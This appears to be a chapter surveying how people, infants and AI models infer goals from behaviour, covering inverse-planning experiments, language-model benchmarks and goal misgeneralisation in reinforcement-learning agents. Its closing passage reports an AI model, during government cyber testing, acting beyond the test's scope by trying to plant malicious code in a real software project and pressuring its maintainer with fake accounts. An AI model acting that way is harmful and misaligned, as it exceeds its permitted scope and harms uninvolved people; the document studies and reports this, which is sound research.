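People infer others' goals without special training, whereas AssistanceZero had to train with simulated builders before it could infer what someone was building. When a guest gets up from the table and opens a kitchen drawer, the host immediately thinks of a spoon or a corkscrew, although the guest could want many other things. Bayes' rule describes how to weigh candidate goals against each other, but not how an observer comes up with them. Psychologists have long studied both steps, but most computational models of human goal inference cover only the weighing and start from a short, fixed list of goals.

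### Watching a figure move through a maze

Baker and colleagues tested whether inverse planning predicts people's judgements. Sixteen people watched animations of a dot moving through a grid 17 squares wide and nine high. Goals A and B were in the upper and lower right corners, and the position of goal C varied between versions. A wall extended up from the bottom edge, sometimes with a gap in it. The researchers told participants that the dots were intelligent aliens heading for goals. Each of the 99 animations paused partway, and participants picked the most likely goal and rated the other two relative to it.

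The researchers compared these ratings with four models. All of them assume a noisily rational actor, but they differ in the goals the actor can have:

- **Single goal:** the actor pursues one goal until it gets there.
- **Changing goal:** after any step, the actor may switch to another goal with a fixed probability.
- **Subgoal:** the actor may visit one other place on the way to its final goal.
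- **Last move:** the goal is probably whatever the actor has just moved towards. This is the changing-goal model with a switching probability of 1.

Two further experiments used the same kind of maze. The table shows the correlation between each model's predictions and people's answers, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Task | Single goal | Changing goal | Subgoal | Last move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
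| Rate the goals when the animation pauses | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| See the whole path, then rate the goals at an earlier point | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| See several paths, then predict one from a new start | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

In the first task, the last-move rule did almost as well as the best model because the two made similar predictions for most animations. They could be distinguished only in animations where the wall had a gap.

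#### Gaps and changes of direction

If the wall in the maze is solid, an actor heading for either A or B has to go around the top, so that path doesn't help the observer choose between them. If the wall has a gap, an actor heading for B would normally take that shortcut, so the same path around the wall is evidence for A. Suppose nine in ten actors who want B use the gap, and nine in ten who want A go around. If the observer initially considers A and B equally likely, seeing the actor go around makes the odds nine to one for A.

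Participants reasoned this way. After the dot had gone around a wall with a gap, they rated goal A nearly twice as likely as goal B, even when the dot's latest steps fitted both goals equally well. The last-move rule gave A and B about the same rating.

If the dot then turned towards B, participants quickly changed their minds, but the single-goal model still gave A a higher probability. Suppose the path so far has reduced B's probability to 1%, and the next step is seven times as likely for an actor who wants B as for one who wants anything else. An observer who assumes a single goal raises B's probability to only 7%, while one who allows a 25% chance that the actor has just picked a new goal at random from the three raises it to 41%. A switching probability of 25% best fitted people's ratings in the first experiment.

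The figure rose to 65% in the second experiment, where another 16 people judged earlier moments in a path they had already seen. Baker and colleagues suggest that looking back may itself have made people more inclined to infer a change of goal. People also seemed to assume that the actors were less reliable than in the first experiment, perhaps because the instructions said that scientists weren't sure how the aliens decided where to go.

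#### Detours

In the third experiment, 23 people saw an alien take up to four paths to the same marked goal. They then judged whether it would take a direct or indirect path from a new starting point. If the earlier paths had passed just above a wall blocking the way, people expected the direct path. If the alien had passed through the same square with no wall there, they inferred that it wanted to visit that square and would do so again.

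Longer detours strengthened this inference, as did detours to the same place from different starting points. Someone who stops at the same street corner on the way home from the office, the doctor and the gym probably has business there. An observer could explain any path perfectly by adding enough subgoals, but each one lowers the prior probability of the explanation. A small deviation is therefore more likely to be a slip, while a long or repeated one can justify adding a subgoal.

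The subgoal model fitted best in this experiment, and the changing-goal model fitted best in the other two. Baker and colleagues suggest that participants worked out from the animations as a whole what kind of goals the aliens had. In each experiment, the model that best matched people's judgements also gave the dots' movements the highest probability. The researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so it still needs to be tested separately.

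### Guessing a word from lettered blocks

In the maze, participants chose from three labelled goals. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* reports an experiment called Block Words, in which participants had no such list. One hundred people watched animations of someone stacking lettered blocks into a tower to spell a word. They were told only that it was an English word of three to eight letters. Each time the animation paused, they could type in new guesses and remove old ones. A correct guess earned ten cents divided by the number of guesses on the list, which discouraged people from listing every possible word. Each person saw eight of the 16 scenarios.

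The available blocks could spell between 145 and 807 words, depending on the scenario. Exact inference has to simulate a planner for every one of them. The researchers proposed that people instead think of a few likely words and check those against the moves. Their model is a particle filter, a method that keeps a small set of weighted hypotheses and refreshes it as evidence arrives. After each move, it works as follows:

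1. Propose new words by completing the letters that the person has just stacked, using statistics about which letters follow one another in English. If those letters don't look like part of a word, consider whether the person was clearing the way to a block underneath, or start from another tower.
2. Simulate a planner for each new word and give the word a weight: its prior probability, times the probability that the planner would have made all the moves so far, divided by the probability of proposing the word.
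3. Multiply the weight of each older word by the probability that someone spelling it would make the latest move.
4. Draw a fixed number of words from the whole set, with heavier words more likely to survive, and merge duplicates.

The division in step 2 keeps ease of recall from counting as evidence. If the model proposes one word six times as often as another, each copy of it counts for a sixth as much.

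Suppose someone puts I on top of N and K, which suggests PINK, and then puts T on top of P. The letters INK still suggest PINK, but a person spelling it would now have to take the T off. If putting T there wastes two moves, then at the best-fitting reliability of β = 1, someone spelling PINK would be about seven times (exp(2)) less likely to do it than to make a useful move. The filter is therefore likely to drop PINK, while a model that only completes visible letters keeps proposing it.

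#### Comparison with exact inference and with guessing alone

The researchers compared the filter with exact inference and with a guessing model, which proposes words without checking them against the moves. They measured each method's similarity to people by the overlap between its probability distribution over words and people's, from 0 for no shared words to 1 for identical distributions. The filter and the guessing model in the table each use 20 samples.

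| Model | Similarity to people | Probability given to the correct word | Seconds per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle filter | 0.34 | 17% | 0.44 |
| Exact inference | 0.31 | 15% | 7.31 |
| Guessing alone | 0.32 | 15% | 0.001 |

With only two hypotheses, the filter's similarity to people's guesses rose slightly, to 0.35. This version also came closest to matching how much those guesses varied. The similarity between two halves of the participants was 0.44, so even the best model leaves much unexplained.

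The filter was more accurate than exact inference, even though exact inference considers every word. This can happen because exact inference is exact only relative to an assumed prior and planner, and the researchers didn't choose their words at random from that prior. The overall differences in similarity are also small. Scenarios designed to distinguish between the models give clearer evidence.

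In one scenario, the person put M on top of F, which made MAKE and FAKE less likely than TAKE. People's judgements reflected this, as did the results of the filter and exact inference, but not those of guessing alone. In another, the word was CHUMP and the early moves suggested JUMP and HUMP. Most people didn't think of CHUMP until the last step, which was also when it first appeared among the two-hypothesis filter's guesses. Exact inference had already given it a substantial probability at the previous pause.

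Other scenarios began with moves that seemed to spell one word but only prepared the way for another. In one, people and the two-hypothesis filter gave ATOM and CUSTOM a high probability because of the misleading start. People held on to such guesses longer than filters with more hypotheses did, perhaps because people don't look for new candidates after every move. The researchers excluded 139 of the 800 responses because the participant had added guesses without removing any. Some of these people may have misunderstood the task, but others may have been slow to give up a guess, so excluding their responses could understate this tendency.

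The filter's first step requires the observer to know which subgoals tend to go together in the environment. For example, English speakers know how words continue, and a host knows what people fetch from kitchen drawers. People in the think-aloud study of unfamiliar games had less of this knowledge and often borrowed ideas from games they knew. The designers of Block Words hope to get this knowledge for other settings from language models.

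### What infants expect of an actor

Inverse planning assumes that actors have goals and pursue them efficiently. Babies can't rate goals on a scale, but they tend to look longer at events that surprise them. Researchers therefore show babies the same kind of behaviour several times, change the scene, and measure how long the babies look at different outcomes.

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) describes two classic experiments of this kind. In one, from 1998, Amanda Woodward showed infants aged five and nine months a hand that repeatedly reached for a ball on the left instead of a bear on the right. After the toys swapped places, the infants looked longer if the hand reached left for the bear than if it reached right for the ball. They had expected it to go for the same toy, even though this meant a new movement. The earlier reaches fitted two goals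 equally well, getting the ball and reaching to the left. Swapping the toys separated these goals, just as swapping the kitchen and garden does at the fork.

In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995) studied whether infants expect efficient action towards a goal. Infants watched a small circle jump over an obstacle to reach a large circle. Once the obstacle was gone, they were more surprised when the small circle jumped as before than when it took a new, straight path. Other infants, who had seen the small circle jump with no obstacle in its way, did not come to expect the straight path.

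Infants apply these ideas to things without faces or hands, such as a box in a puppet show that seems to move by itself. Csibra (2003) reports in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* that several theorists proposed that infants rely on motion cues. Infants can also recognise goals that concern other agents, such as helping or hindering someone trying to get up a hill. In *Help or Hinder*, Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009) extended inverse planning to such social goals by modelling several agents who plan in the same environment.

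#### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

Gandhi and colleagues turned experiments like these into a large set of animations of simple shapes in a grid, so researchers could test infants and machines on the same material. Each test begins with eight videos of consistent behaviour, followed by an expected or an unexpected outcome. A machine gets a pair of outcomes right if it gives the unexpected one a higher surprise score, so chance is 50%.

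Gandhi and colleagues trained three neural networks on thousands of videos. Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues used inverse planning instead (*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, 2022). Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues showed some of the videos to 11-month-old infants over Zoom, with just under 50 infants per task (*Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, 2023).

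| What the test assumes | Inverse planning | Neural networks | Infants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents prefer objects, not places | 99.7% | 26–48% | Surprised as predicted |
| Different agents may prefer different objects | 99.2% | 48–50% | No clear difference |
| Agents settle for another object if their favourite is out of reach | 99.7% | 74–82% | No clear difference |
| Agents fetch a key only when they need it | 98.5% | 67–80% | No clear difference |
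| Agents take efficient paths, unless they were inefficient before | 96.0% | 83–89% | Surprised when an efficient agent became inefficient; otherwise unclear |

The network that scored 26% had learned that agents prefer places, although its training videos contained evidence against this. The other two mostly predicted that an agent would go to the nearer object, whatever it had chosen before. Hein and Diepold report in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants* that a video transformer, a later kind of network, matched infants more closely, though its errors still revealed problems.

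The inverse-planning model assumes that each agent has its own preferences and its own reliability β, and estimates both from the eight videos. If the model initially treats every strength of preference between two objects as equally likely, then after an agent has chosen the same object eight times, the probability that the agent will choose it again is 9/10. For a new agent, the probability is 1/2. The comparison with the networks isn't entirely fair, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave their model the positions of the objects and the rules of the grid, while the networks had to learn from the videos.

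The model also did well on tasks where infants showed no clear expectation, so its near-perfect score doesn't mean it reasons as infants do. Stojnić and colleagues suggest several reasons for the infants' results. The key was unfamiliar, and a new agent may have attracted attention simply because it was new. In some tests the obstacles also moved between the eight videos and the outcome, so infants may have thought the agent was in a new place and not expected it to keep its old goal. Null results from groups of this size don't show that infants lack the ability, especially since earlier studies with simpler scenes had found some of these expectations.

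Before they can talk, infants thus seem to narrow down the possible goals by assuming that goals concern objects and that actors don't take needless detours. The second is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann argued any observer needs. The experiments don't show whether infants are born with these assumptions, since an 11-month-old has watched people for most of a year. Stojnić and colleagues describe competing accounts, including one in which the knowledge grows out of infants' own experience of acting. Liu and Spelke (2016) also treat the origins of this knowledge as an open question.

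### Actors who follow a script

The researchers drew the paths in the maze experiments, so no real person was trying to reach A, B or C. The high correlations therefore show that people's judgments resemble the model's, but not that either would be right about a real person's goal. Block Words has correct answers, but the researchers chose both the words and the moves, sometimes to mislead the viewer. No real actor tried to hide a goal in any of these experiments, and adult participants knew from the start that there was a goal to find.

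The noisily rational model may describe people's judgements about others' goals better than it describes how people actually act. It predicted people's actions badly in the recordings of them building houses in Minecraft. Baker and colleagues think people's mental model of others may be simpler than the way others really behave. If so, human observers would make some of the same mistakes as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), and agreement between the two would not be evidence that they had found the right goal.

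The small settings also leave out what the actor believes. The maze models assume the dot knows where every wall and gap is. In a real building, someone who walks past a shortcut may want to go elsewhere or may not know the shortcut exists, so the observer has to infer the goal and the belief together. Baker and colleagues suggest recording how people plan their own routes in an environment, then checking whether those plans predict how they interpret someone else's route.

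## Tests of language models that infer goals

In the Block Words experiment, knowledge of likely goals came from English spelling. Its designers hoped that language models could also provide such knowledge, since they learn from text that describes many people doing things for reasons. Given a kitchen with oats, fruit and a blender, a model can suggest porridge, a smoothie or a parfait without a list of possible dishes.

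This is an advantage, since Bayes' rule can't raise the probability of a goal that nobody has proposed. But a model that knows which goals are common can also give the right answer without using the behaviour. Suppose someone picks up a mug, and the odds are 99 to 1 that they want it for coffee rather than for watering seedlings. They then walk towards the greenhouse, and each step is seven times as likely if they want to water seedlings. An observer who applies Bayes' rule gives the seedlings 7% after one step, 33% after two and 78% after three. An observer who knows only what mugs are usually for still expects coffee. The two observers would get nearly the same score on a test that contains only ordinary errands.

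### Two ways to use a language model

Researchers can describe the behaviour to a language model and ask for the goal directly. Alternatively, they can let the model propose goals and have a planner or an explicit probability calculation weigh them. Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, compared the two designs. ("Theory of mind" is the psychologists' term for working out what others believe and want.) Their method, LAIP, has three steps:

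1. A language model writes a list of hypotheses about what the person wants.
2. Before each action, the model considers what the person can see and estimates how likely each possible action would be under each hypothesis.
3. Once the person has acted, an ordinary program applies Bayes' rule.

In the main test, a simulated diner starts in a room with a view of a Chinese restaurant. A Mexican restaurant is also open. The diner walks on to a third room, sees whether a Japanese restaurant is open, then turns back and eats at the Chinese one. If the Japanese restaurant is closed, the walk suggests that the diner likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. If the Japanese restaurant is open, the same walk suggests no strong preference.

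With the Japanese restaurant closed, LAIP gave that ranking a probability of 48%, using OpenAI's GPT-4o as its language model. GPT-4o gave it 1.2% when asked directly. With the restaurant open, LAIP gave it 0.3% and GPT-4o gave it 1.9%, so GPT-4o's direct answers hardly depended on whether the restaurant was open. Two more elaborate prompting methods made GPT-4o more confident that the diner preferred Chinese food, though the Chinese restaurant was merely where the walk ended.

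The next test used ten different walks and seven language models. LAIP's answers correlated with an exact calculation for every model, reaching 0.94 for GPT-4o, while the direct answers showed no significant correlation for any model. Having a program do the arithmetic greatly improved the results of some smaller models but made no difference for GPT-4o. All the methods received the same list of hypotheses, so the test measures how well they weigh goals but not how well they come up with them.

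### Questions about household videos

MMToM-QA is a harder test because people search for objects in a whole apartment. According to *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026), it contains 134 video clips and 600 questions about people's goals and beliefs. Gelpí and colleagues report that on the 300 goal questions, human participants scored 74.0%, GPT-4 scored 34.0% and LAIP with GPT-4 scored 67.5%. When the person in the scene had just updated a belief, GPT-4 got only 2.7% of the questions right. Guessing would have done better, so GPT-4 must have misread these scenes consistently. LAIP scored 80.4% on these questions, higher than human participants. When the person in the scene held a false belief, LAIP scored only 46.6%, compared with 76.7% for human participants.

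Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, traced many such errors to models keeping poor track of events in the story. In their method, a language model translates the story into a starting situation and a list of actions. A program then carries out each listed action that is possible and records where each object is and who has seen it. The same language model uses this record to answer the question. The record raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the goal questions from 51.5% to 89.0%.

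Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*, supplement an explicit probability calculation with a separate record of what each person has seen, heard and done. An event can change the score of a candidate answer only if the person had access to it and it bears on the question.

| Study | Model | Goal questions, unaided | Goal questions, with the study's method | People |
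|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gelpí and colleagues | GPT-4 | 34.0% | 67.5% | 74.0% |
| Yi and colleagues | GPT-4o | 43.5% | 85.7% | |
| Yi and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51.5% | 89.0% | |
| Liao and colleagues | GPT-4o | 32.3% | 90.3% | 88.5% |
| Liao and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 49.7% | 91.3% | 88.5% |

The human scores differ between studies, so the figures are comparable only within a row. Even so, several generations of models were clearly weak at inferring goals. Unaided, GPT-5.4 correctly answered 98% of the questions about beliefs but only half of those about goals. It is the newest model in these studies but older than the models that solved ARC-AGI-3, so the best models of late 2026 may do better.

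A language model can still reason badly from a correct record. Yi and colleagues inspected 40 questions that GPT-4o still got wrong with their method, 20 of them from a second benchmark with several people in each scene. In 27 of the 40, the record was correct but the reasoning was wrong. In one of these, Karen opens a microwave, sees a bag of chips and leaves it there. GPT-4o concluded that she was looking for chips, although leaving them suggests that she wasn't.

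### Learning a task from one to three demonstrations

A robot that has to repeat a task in a new room needs a goal it can plan with. In *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025) write each candidate goal as a short computer program. One program might pick out the utensils in any scene and require the robot to put them upright in a pot, in order of size. A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, proposes several programs based on the demonstrations. A planner scores them, and the model uses the scores to revise its proposals.

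The score depends on what else the demonstrator could have done. Suppose someone puts a mug on a coaster and keeps it upright while moving it. If only one in twenty easy ways of moving the mug would have kept it upright, a program that requires the mug to stay upright makes the demonstration about twenty times as likely as one that doesn't. Three such demonstrations multiply the odds in favour of that requirement by about 8,000. If nearly every easy movement keeps the mug upright, the demonstration gives almost no evidence for the requirement, just as a forward step in the corridor gives no evidence about the four objects.

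The researchers tested the method on 35 simulated tasks with coloured shapes on a table. The results table shows how often the inferred program produced the right behaviour in new layouts.

| Tasks | Demonstrations | With the planner's scores | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving and ordering objects | 1 | 30% | 19% |
| Moving and ordering objects | 3 | 59% | 22% |
| The same with conditions, counting or complex selection | 3 | 24% | 14% |

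Two extra demonstrations nearly doubled the success rate when the planner was used but hardly changed it otherwise. The difference in the last row is small enough to be due to chance.

On four long tidying tasks with a real robot arm, the method found the demonstrator's intention in three after a single demonstration. Its plans were right in 42% of new scenes after one demonstration and 57% after three. Without the planner's scores, the result after three demonstrations fell to 10%, and the model never found the intended program. These percentages count correct plans, even if the arm missed or dropped objects when carrying them out.

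### Goals that emerge in conversation

People often say part of what they want and fill in the rest later. Someone may ask for cake ingredients, then specify a vanilla cake for twelve, then rule out dairy. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) extends assistance games to goals that change in this way. Its method, GOOD, keeps a list of possible goals in plain English. After each exchange, a language model adds goals, removes those that no longer fit and ranks the rest. In one version, the model compares the goals two at a time and a program counts wins and losses.

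The researchers tested the ranking step separately on 30 multiple-choice questions. With 20 candidate answers that included several wordings of the correct one, comparing candidates in pairs put a correct answer first every time. Asking GPT-5.4-mini directly for the most likely candidate succeeded 59% of the time. When the model had to write the candidates itself, comparing them in pairs succeeded only 33% of the time, no better than answering the question directly. The questions weren't about people's goals, but the result shows that even perfect ranking is of little use if the correct answer isn't among the candidates.

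In simulated grocery shopping, household robotics and coding, at least one version of GOOD matched or outperformed assistants that kept only the conversation or a summary of it. The advantage was larger in robotics and coding than in shopping, where many different baskets can satisfy the same customer. Language models played the users and did most of the scoring. In a small check, human raters ranked the methods in much the same order.

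### When to ask a question

Conversation also lets a helper ask about the goal. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, give a rule for deciding when a question is worth the interruption. Their robot helps a cook who has stated a loose preference, such as "something sweet and healthy". It infers the dish from the preference and the cook's actions together, and asks a question when

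H > C · log n, where H = −Σ p(g) log p(g)

Here n is the number of dishes the robot considers plausible, p(g) is the probability of dish g, and C is the penalty for interrupting. The entropy H measures the robot's uncertainty and is largest, at log n, when all n dishes are equally likely. The robot asks when its uncertainty, as a share of this maximum, is greater than C. The penalty is highest just after a question and falls steadily to a minimum, which keeps the robot from asking again right away.

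Suppose C falls from 1 to 0.5 over ten steps and there are four plausible dishes. If all four are equally likely, the robot asks again after one step. If one dish has a probability of 70% and the others 10% each, the robot's uncertainty is 68% of the maximum, and it waits seven steps. If one dish has a probability of 90% and the others share the rest equally, the robot's uncertainty is 31% of the maximum, and it doesn't ask.

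The robot chooses a question by estimating how much the answer would reduce H on average. If it can't decide between porridge and a parfait, "warm or chilled?" would tell it which to make, while "do you want fruit?" is useless because both contain fruit. The rule doesn't account for whether the answer would change what the robot does next. If all four dishes began with boiling water, the next step would be the same whatever the answer.

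The researchers simulated 967 cooking sessions with 30 recipes that the robot didn't know in advance. The recipes took about 23 steps on average.

| Method | Steps at which the robot's best guess was right | Unnecessary steps per session |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller language model alone | 56% | 13.1 |
| Larger language model alone | 45% | 11.4 |
| Actions only | 50% | 11.8 |
| Conversation only (GOOD, from Ma and colleagues) | 57% | 13.4 |
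| Actions and language, no questions | 58% | 4.9 |
| Actions and language, with questions, smaller model | 75% | 4.1 |
| Actions and language, with questions, larger model | 79% | 3.1 |

Combining actions with language removed most of the unnecessary steps but barely improved the robot's best guess. That guess improved when the robot asked questions, about two per session. Without questions, the right dish was among its top three guesses 98% of the time, which may be enough to choose a useful next step.

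The simulated cooks never made mistakes or changed their minds, and they cooked familiar dishes like pasta, stew and salad. Ghose and colleagues also ran three trials with a real robot and members of their research group. In one, the robot asked "Would you use the pan or the bowl to assemble the dish?" and correctly concluded that the dish was a salad. In another, it started blending a smoothie before it had fetched all the ingredients. The robot needed 12 to 14 seconds of processing time at each step.

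### Prior knowledge or evidence from behaviour?

One way to test whether a model uses behaviour to infer goals is to show it more behaviour and see whether its answers improve. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) did this in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, using four kinds of planning problem, including stacking blocks and delivering packages. Each model received the rules, the starting situation, a list of possible goals and between 10% and 100% of the actions in a plan. It then scored the goals and returned the one with the highest score, or all of them if several tied. An answer counted as correct if it included the true goal.

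The comparison method uses landmarks, which are actions required to reach a goal. It ranks each goal by the percentage of its landmarks that have been observed. If someone has taken two of the four required actions for one goal and one of the five for another, the first goal ranks higher, with 50% against 20%.

| Share of actions seen | Landmarks | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
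| 10% | 45% | 67% | 47% | 44% |
| 30% | 59% | 69% | 37% | 32% |
| 50% | 69% | 77% | 45% | 36% |
| 70% | 87% | 86% | 55% | 38% |
| 100% | 99% | 97% | 79% | 45% |

The high scores in the first row are partly due to long answers. In the block problems, GPT-5.4 returned about six of the 20 goals when it saw 10% of the actions. Its list included the true goal 53% of the time, while a random choice of six would have included it about a third of the time. With 30% of the actions, both GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o returned shorter lists and left out the true goal more often. A fourth model, Qwen 3.5-9B, often gave no usable answer.

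The models' explanations show what went wrong when the actions fitted many goals. GPT-4o chose one goal although several others fitted equally well. GPT-5.4 correctly narrowed one problem down to four candidates, including the true goal, but then picked a wrong one. GPT-OSS sometimes mistook a halfway stage for the finished arrangement. The instructions didn't mention that actions might be missing, which probably made this mistake more likely.

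Gusmão and colleagues interpret GPT-4o's flat scores as a sign that it relied on prior knowledge, but that may be only part of the explanation. As GPT-4o saw more actions, its average list shrank from about four goals to fewer than two while its accuracy stayed the same, so it must have used some of the evidence to discard wrong goals. It also tended to favour the first goal on the list, regardless of which goals are common. GPT-5.4 once worked out the wrong final stack of ten blocks after seeing every action, the same kind of tracking failure as in the household questions. Giving the objects and actions meaningless names would test the role of prior knowledge more directly. Language models plan much worse with such names, but Gusmão and colleagues leave the corresponding test of goal recognition to later work.

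#### The same actions in a different context

Another approach keeps the behaviour fixed and changes what it implies, as in the restaurant test. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) showed people and models the same clips with different written rules. In each clip, a player in a maze needs keys to reach one of four gems. Their method uses a small language model to turn the rules and pictures into a planning problem, then applies inverse planning. The table shows how closely each set of answers correlated with people's. The last column gives the correlation between one half of the participants and the other.

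| Rule | GPT-4o | OpenAI o3 | Language model with inverse planning | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A key opens one door of its colour | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Each door needs two keys | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| A key opens every door of its colour | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| A key opens one door of a different colour | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

The reasoning model o3 agreed with people about as well as inverse planning did, except when keys were reusable. In one clip, the player heads for a blue key on the right. If each key opens one door, this points to gem B, because a player who wanted any other gem would have gone for the nearer keys on the left. If keys are reusable, the key on the right also opens both doors on the way to gem A, so people rated A and B about equally likely. o3 instead rated the two gems about equally when each key opened one door, and strongly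 favoured B when keys were reusable. Each changed rule was tested on only 16 clips, so the size of the drop in o3's agreement with people is uncertain.

A choice can also reflect circumstances rather than preferences. Gelpí and colleagues gave LAIP and a directly prompted model four lunch choices made by a simulated office worker, Alice. Illness, location or a lack of options kept her from eating what she liked three times, and once she chose Thai food. LAIP put 37% of its probability on two hypotheses that matched her real tastes, for Thai and Indian food. The directly prompted model put 5% on them and 62% on a liking for plain or comforting food. In this single invented story, the directly prompted model treated forced choices as free ones.

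#### Unusual goals

None of these studies compares common goals with deliberately odd ones while keeping the evidence from behaviour equally strong. The tabletop tasks of Zandonati and colleagues come closest, since their rules are arbitrary. One rule is to move the circles to the top right if there is a triangle on the table, and otherwise to move the boxes there. On the harder tasks of this kind, making more guesses hardly helped the model without planner scores, because it rarely proposed a plausible explanation. When the scores guided its revisions, the model found the right program within five guesses about as often as people did with one.

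A direct test could use films of people doing the same kitchen tasks for ordinary and unusual purposes, such as mixing flour, salt and water to make either bread or modelling dough. Some models would see the whole film and others only the opening scene, before anyone has moved. Scores from the opening scene would show how well models can guess the goal from prior knowledge alone. If seeing the whole film improved scores only for ordinary purposes, the models would be using behaviour only to choose among goals they already expected.

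Asking questions can help a robot infer unusual goals, but only if the questions allow for unexpected answers. If a robot asks someone making modelling dough "white or wholemeal?", choosing either one won't correct its assumption that they are making bread.

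## Trained agents whose training allowed more than one goal

An agent trained by reinforcement learning gets its goal from the rewards it receives, which can be just as ambiguous as the behaviour a helper uses to guess a person's goal. If two goals earn the same reward in every level the agent plays, the rewards don't favour either one. When the agent later meets a situation where the two goals require different actions, it may skilfully pursue the wrong one. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that it can happen even if the designers specified the goal perfectly.

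### A coin that always lay at the end

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The player starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle is fatal, and the coin is the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so an agent can practise on as many as it needs.

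In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers trained agents on levels like these and then moved the coin to random places the player could reach. The agents generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

The score alone can hide the fact that an agent has learned a different goal from the intended one. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end. When the coin was placed at random, the agent still got it in 59.13% of levels. But a coin often lies on the way to the end, and a baseline agent got it 55.50% of the time. The trained agent ran past the coin rather than looking for it, and may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid lava, monsters and places where it could get stuck.

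The 2021 experiments also included mazes. A mouse that had always found its cheese in the upper right corner during training still went there when the cheese was elsewhere. In another maze, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem. That choice was a mistake only if the designers wanted lines, and training on yellow lines alone couldn't show whether the colour or the shape mattered.

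*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and others, gives other kinds of examples. One agent earned reward by visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and learned to follow a partner that visited them in that order. When a new partner visited them in a wrong order, the agent kept following and lost reward. In another case, a language model was given examples of evaluating expressions by first asking for the values of unknown variables. When an expression had no unknowns, the model still output a needless question.

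### One ambiguity, two inference problems

In the original CoinRun levels, an agent can earn the full reward by seeking the coin, heading for the wall at the end or running right. All of these goals are in the learner's feasible set, and IRL methods choose from such a set by a stated rule, such as the widest margin. Training a neural network also selects some way of behaving, but by a rule nobody chose. The result presumably depends on what the network learns most easily, and running right takes less perception than spotting a coin.

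An observer of the trained agent faces the same ambiguity, because success in the training levels fits all these goals equally well. Moving the coin helps distinguish them, but a miss is stronger evidence than a success. Suppose an agent whose goal is the coin gets it in 95% of the altered levels, and an agent whose goal is to reach the end gets it in 59%. If the observer starts with a 50% probability that the agent's goal is the coin, seeing it get the coin in one level raises that probability to only 62%, while seeing it miss in one level lowers it to 11%.

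Missing the coin is evidence about an agent's goal only if the agent was able to get it. The 2021 study therefore counted agents that died or got stuck separately from agents that reached the end without the coin. The second group's goal could still have been either to reach the wall or just to run right. A level that ends on the left could distinguish between these goals.

The right fix for a failure also depends on whether the agent lacks skill or has the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of the world and a learned reward. A better model of the world makes the agent more skilled, but if the learned reward is biased, the agent will also pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

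### Training on levels that separate the goals

Designers can add training levels in which the intended goal and the other possible goals lead to different behaviour. In the 2021 study, agents trained with the coin randomly placed more often were less likely to run to the end without it. The coin doesn't have to appear everywhere during training. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level also went for coins anywhere else. This fits the theorems on varied environments, in which the kind of variation matters more than the number of environments.

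However, levels that distinguish the true goal from a proxy may be rare in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* studies agents trained with few such levels and then used where most levels are of this kind. If the coin is worth 1 and lies away from the end in one training level out of 1,000, an agent that always runs to the end earns at least 0.999 on average. Correcting this behaviour would add at most 0.001 to the average reward that training maximises.

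The paper's alternative is to minimise the agent's greatest regret across levels. Regret is the best possible reward in a level minus the reward the agent gets there. An agent that misses the coin in that level has a regret of 1, however rare the level is, so training concentrates on that level. In the paper's grid worlds, methods based on regret were more robust than training on randomly drawn levels, though they didn't succeed in every case. The approach can't help if no available level distinguishes between the goals.

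### A harmful act with two explanations

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well AI models could hack into computer networks. The models had to retrieve a protected piece of data (the "flag") from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of Claude Mythos 5's 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test. The attempt failed, and AISI (2026) reports no real-world harm.

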